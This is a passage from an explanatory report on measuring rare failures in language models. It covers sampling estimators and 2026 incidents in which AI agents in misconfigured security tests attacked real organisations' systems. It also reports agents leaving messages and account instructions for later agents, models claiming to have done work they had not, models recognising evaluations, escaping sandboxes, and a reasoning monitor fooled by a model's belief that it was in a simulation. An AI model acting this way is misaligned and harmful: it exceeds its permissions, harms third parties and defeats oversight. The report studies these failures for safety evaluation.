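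A developer could use this pattern for monitoring. The readability index needs several complete sentences, but a program can count repeated tokens while the model is still writing and stop the answer early. An experiment on children's stories cannot show whether harmful answers have equally simple warning signs.

### Copying the promising beginnings

Liu and colleagues published a third approach in October 2026, weighted ensemble sampling, which physicists introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind together. It too leaves the model unchanged, and works as follows:

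1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Have the model extend every answer by a fixed number of tokens.
3. Group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing from the group's members at random, in proportion to their weights, so that small groups gain copies and large groups lose members.
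5. Divide each group's total weight equally among its new members.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that failed.

Consider ten partial answers, each with a weight of 0.1. Nine look harmless and have a 0.1% chance of ending in failure, while the tenth has turned hostile and has a 20% chance. The expected total weight of failures is

9 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209.

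Now give each group five places. The harmless group's weight of 0.9 becomes five weights of 0.18, and the hostile answer becomes five copies with weights of 0.02. The expected total is

5 × 0.18 × 0.001 + 5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

exactly as before. The chance that a hostile answer ends in failure, and so gives the evaluator something to count, has risen from 20% to 67%. The variance has fallen by a factor of 3.5.

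In practice the members of a group differ in their chance of failure, and a random draw may leave out the riskiest one. But members are drawn in proportion to their weights, so draws that underrepresent it and draws that overrepresent it cancel out on average. The number of hostile beginnings also varies by chance, but the model produces them at its natural rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups.

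Bad groups increase the variance. In the example, a failure among the harmless-looking answers adds 0.18 to the estimate instead of 0.1. If the groups do not separate risky beginnings from safe ones, the method can do worse than naive sampling.

A judge's score gives little information when an answer is still only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues first group answers with similar internal activations, which can contain early signs of how the answer will end. They switch to grouping by the judge's score later. They tested this on toxic continuations of a children's story, using a 33-million-parameter model and 14,336 answers per run. The failure probability was about 1 in 80,000. The table shows how many naive answers it would take to match the precision of one answer in the ensemble.

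| How they grouped the partial answers | Equivalent naive answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 |
| By the judge's score | 0.38 |
| By activations, then by score (best version) | 2.16 |

Two other versions that started with activations came out at 2.02 and 1.01. Even the best version was imprecise, with a standard deviation across runs of 1.6 times the true probability. The reference value is uncertain too, because it is based on about 13 failures in a million naive answers.

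Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' estimator on the same task. The spread of its results implies a figure of about 0.6, worse than naive sampling and far from a 10- to 20-fold saving. Much of the gap comes from counting the 10,240 answers, out of 14,336, that were used to construct the sampler. Counting only the 4,096 used for the estimate gives about 2.2. An evaluator who uses one altered copy for hundreds of requests, as Angell and colleagues did, can spread the answers used in construction over all of them.

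The second test used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per run. The table gives the average of five runs for three of the requests.

| Subject of the request | 10,000 naive answers | Altered copy | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference each time. But these failures are common enough to estimate by naive sampling. For the first two requests, 1,024 naive answers would have given about equally precise estimates. The ensemble was clearly more precise only for the third, where its spread was less than half that expected from naive sampling.

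### Choosing between them

The table compares the three methods. Its last row gives roughly the smallest probability for which the researchers had naive samples to compare with.

| | Angell and colleagues | Dorman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Model weights | Answers, and a way to continue partial ones | The same, plus activations for the best version |
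| Bias | None, if the sampler can give every harmful answer | Some, shrinking as runs get longer | None |
| Main source of variance | Uneven weights | Slow movement between kinds of answer | Failures in groups that looked harmless |
| If the definition of failure widens | May need a new altered copy | Can reuse samples for a new threshold on the same score | Can reuse the same answers |
| Smallest probability checked | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 80,000 |

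Access to a model's weights matters most to outside evaluators, who seldom have it for commercial models. They could use a weighted ensemble grouped by the judge's score alone, but on the toxic stories that version did worse than naive sampling. Tilting needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Dorman and colleagues note that when the property of interest is nearly always zero, as harmfulness often is, someone must first build a smoother substitute.

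Developers change their definitions of harm as they learn about new risks, so reusing earlier samples can save a good deal of work. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of a harmful answer in one test from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. The reused weighted ensemble was within about 2% of the new value when it had first grouped answers by activations. Reused samples from the altered copy gave an estimate 58% too low, because a sampler tuned to produce the most toxic stories seldom produces the milder ones that now counted. Mixing in samples from the original model keeps the estimate unbiased in principle, but the missing answers then appear so rarely, and with such large weights, that most runs give estimates that are too low.

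None of these checks covers probabilities as low as one in a billion. Yang and colleagues did estimate probabilities that low, using a different kind of altered model that needs no examples of the failure. They tested it on events that a program can check, such as whether a particular word fragment appears in the output, so that they had reliable reference values. For such events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, their method used on average less than 1/800 of the computing that naive sampling would need, including the computing used to train the altered model. In their tests, Dorman and colleagues' sampler found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. That sampler rewrites the end of an answer, which makes it hard to reach a failure that looks nothing like the current text.

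Longer outputs will be harder for any method that multiplies weights token by token. The answers in these experiments ran to at most a few hundred tokens, while an agent working on a task may write tens of thousands. A steady 1% difference per token compounds to a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their estimator to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights across turns, but they lacked the computing power to test it. A weighted ensemble avoids the compounding because its weights come from the groups, but it would need early signs of a failure that might happen thousands of tokens later.

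## What is known about rare failures in frontier models in use

Angell and colleagues' method gives a failure rate for prompts that a researcher has chosen. The rate across all user requests would be more useful for deciding whether to rely on a released model, but few such figures have been published. Developers mostly publish qualitative risk ratings and failure rates from tests. In 2026, they and outside evaluators also published accounts of several serious incidents.

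### Ratings and rates

When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% for the older o3, on a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic. A monitor looked for deception in the models' written reasoning. Deception included fairly ordinary faults, such as claiming to have done work that the model had not done. A few thousand conversations are enough to measure a failure this common, so the figure gives little information about severe failures that happen once in a million uses.

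Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave a rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the chance that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, raised the rating to low because security incidents that summer had made the company less certain. Neither rating is a probability per use, so nobody can multiply it by the number of uses to forecast the number of failures.

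Some outside tests have found no failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instances. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate from such a result, but the limit applies only to scenarios like those tested, and only if the evaluators would have recognised sabotage.

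### The incidents of 2026

The most severe misbehaviour that Anthropic has disclosed happened during security tests in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

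A fuller assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the exercises, and the models ran without the security safeguards that released versions have. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Four runs were by Claude Opus 4.7, all against the same target. The other three were by Claude Mythos 5, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and by an internal research model.

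The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's earlier search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

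The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a separate incident in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a security exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' security filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

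| Runs or transcripts searched | Runs with a serious failure | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 runs | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 | 44 runs | 0% |

The first two rows cover almost the same failures, but their rates differ by a factor of about 3,000. The wider search included training runs, logs from subsidiary agents and many tests unrelated to security, so most of its transcripts gave little opportunity for these failures. The 141,006 runs are more relevant, but they also include exercises that were not misconfigured. Counting only the misconfigured exercises would probably give a much higher rate.

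The number of failures is also uncertain. The wider search found all four known incidents, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four before the search began, so finding them is a weaker check than finding unknown ones would be.

AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Nine failures in 43 Mythos 5 runs would give a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs had been independent, but the true uncertainty is larger because they were not. The other five models had no failures, but this is weak evidence about any one of them because they averaged only nine runs each. A model that failed 28% of the time would have a 5% chance of no failures in nine runs.

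AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team contained the incident within about an hour, but it relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' behaviour. An agent that moved data less conspicuously might have continued for longer.

### A situation the tests had left out

Anthropic's audits before release had not shown that its models were capable of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The misconfiguration accidentally created one. This was a missed mode, in the terms of Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasting work.

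Anthropic replicated the situation with simulated systems to see how models would behave in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The incidents were therefore rare mainly because the situation was rare, and more testing on ordinary exercises would have revealed nothing about how models behave in it. If one run in 100,000 put a model in that situation, an 80% failure probability there would add one failure per 125,000 runs to the overall rate.

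Even in the same situation, a model may act differently from one run to the next. The internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the systems were real, so this run would fall in the mildest category if cases were counted by outcome. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic also changed how it classified the failures. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. A count of misaligned behaviour from the same transcripts would therefore have been lower in July than in September.

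These runs do not represent ordinary use well. Few users instruct Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour it found is in other settings.

But the misconfiguration also exposed a weakness in the tests, which were designed on the assumption that the instructions would match the environment. Outside the laboratory, people give agents the wrong permissions or describe systems inaccurately. A failure rate from a test suite in which every environment works as described doesn't apply to those cases.

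### Provoked failures and failures in use

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that it was less likely to escape sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach. In a hypothetical test of this kind, one model might use credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, a similar model in 3.3%, and an older one in 39%.

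These would be provoked rates, meaning the chance of failure in a scenario built to make failure easy. The rate in use therefore depends on how often users' tasks offer a similar opportunity, which a sandbox test doesn't measure. If the model behaved as it had in the test, a provoked rate of 3.1% would mean about one failure in 3,200 tasks when one task in 100 offered the opportunity, and about one in 3.2 million when one task in 100,000 did.

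Safeguards complicate the conversion further. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model and that the general public gets Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A failure that those protections would block counts in a test of Mythos but would not reach a user of Fable.

Provoked rates are more useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. A fall from 39% to about 3% is so large that a few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to detect it. A difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is another matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

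n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967] / 0.002²

scenarios per model. This comes to roughly 120,000, and they must be independent. With 1,000 scenarios per model, the expected counts would be 31 and 33, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 percentage points, four times the difference itself. Minor variations on a few basic scenarios would provide less information than their number suggests. Unless the test was very large, the two figures would therefore give no good reason to prefer either model on this measure.

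A large improvement may also fail to carry over to use. Anthropic has added tests of the incident behaviours to its pre-release checks, so future models are more likely to do well on those tests. As with adversarial training, it is uncertain whether they will do equally well in situations nobody has written a test for. Cotra (2026) makes a similar objection to alignment benchmarks in general in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model safer or taught it to game the benchmark.

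### Models that suspect a test

Any failure rate estimated from tests relies on the assumption that the model would behave the same way in use. This assumption fails if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, even if the prompts are copied exactly from users. In tests for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

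Let a be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and let s and u be its failure probabilities with and without suspicion. The test measures

a × s + (1 − a) × u.

If users' requests seldom arouse suspicion, the failure rate in use is close to u, the rate when the model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, the model suspects a test in 960 of them, and it never fails. By the rule of three, the measured rate is below 0.3%. But only the other 40 cases measure u directly, and 40 successes are compatible with a failure probability of up to about 7%. Running more cases of the same kind is inefficient, because 24 in every 25 would measure s, the rate when the model does suspect a test.

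Even the 40 may be contaminated, since a model can treat a prompt as a test without mentioning it in its output. The better sampling methods described earlier don't solve this problem. Importance sampling can correct for drawing risky prompts too often, but not for answers that change because the model treats the prompt as a test. A tail forecast would extrapolate from scores that all reflect how the model behaves when it treats prompts as tests, rather than how it behaves in use.

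Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. The Mythos 5 incident was dangerous because the model treated real systems as simulated ones. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of cases.

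Anthropic then reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, and added evidence that the environment was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the plan in about 45% of reruns, a similar rate to before. The model stopped pursuing its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

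The direction of the error is therefore unknown. In Anthropic's replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated. If they would recognise a real system and stop, 30% is too high an estimate of how often they would do harm in the same situation outside a test. If they would mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, the estimate could be about right.

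The reasoning that misleads a model can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A monitor like this might catch most failures and still miss nearly all of those in which the model wrongly concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In Anthropic's tests, other monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviours seen in the incidents.

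### Anthropic's case and METR's review

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes eight claims to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without being noticed) and that the misalignment it knows about has low expected harm. It thinks safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It also considers harm from customers' use less likely than harm from its internal use.

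Anthropic's most relevant claim about rare failures is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment affecting all of its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and tests of the models' alignment. It considers two of these arguments strong enough to make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining the arguments.

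Combining the four arguments adds less assurance if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each had a 20% chance of missing severe misalignment. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it 0.16% of the time. If a single cause could make all four fail, the chance could be as high as 20%. A model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test might undermine at least two of the arguments, the alignment tests and the good record of earlier models. Anthropic includes this among the limitations of its case, noting that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. It also acknowledges that some misalignment confined to particular contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

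The wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing as bad as the four known incidents. In those four, the models kept to the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents. It also found that biased reasoning had generally declined from one released model to the next. After the incidents, Anthropic began changing how it trains, tests and monitors its models, as described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

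Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

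Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

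A developer who can show that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe doesn't need to know how often it misbehaves. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and the developer must then show that severe misbehaviour is rare or that safeguards would stop it. METR's doubts about monitoring matter for both, because a clean record is weaker evidence when monitors miss failures. Monitors also cannot count failures in activity they don't cover. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

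Outside evaluators have since obtained more access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low for the models of mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic has also given METR access to employees and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an independent investigation of the four security incidents.
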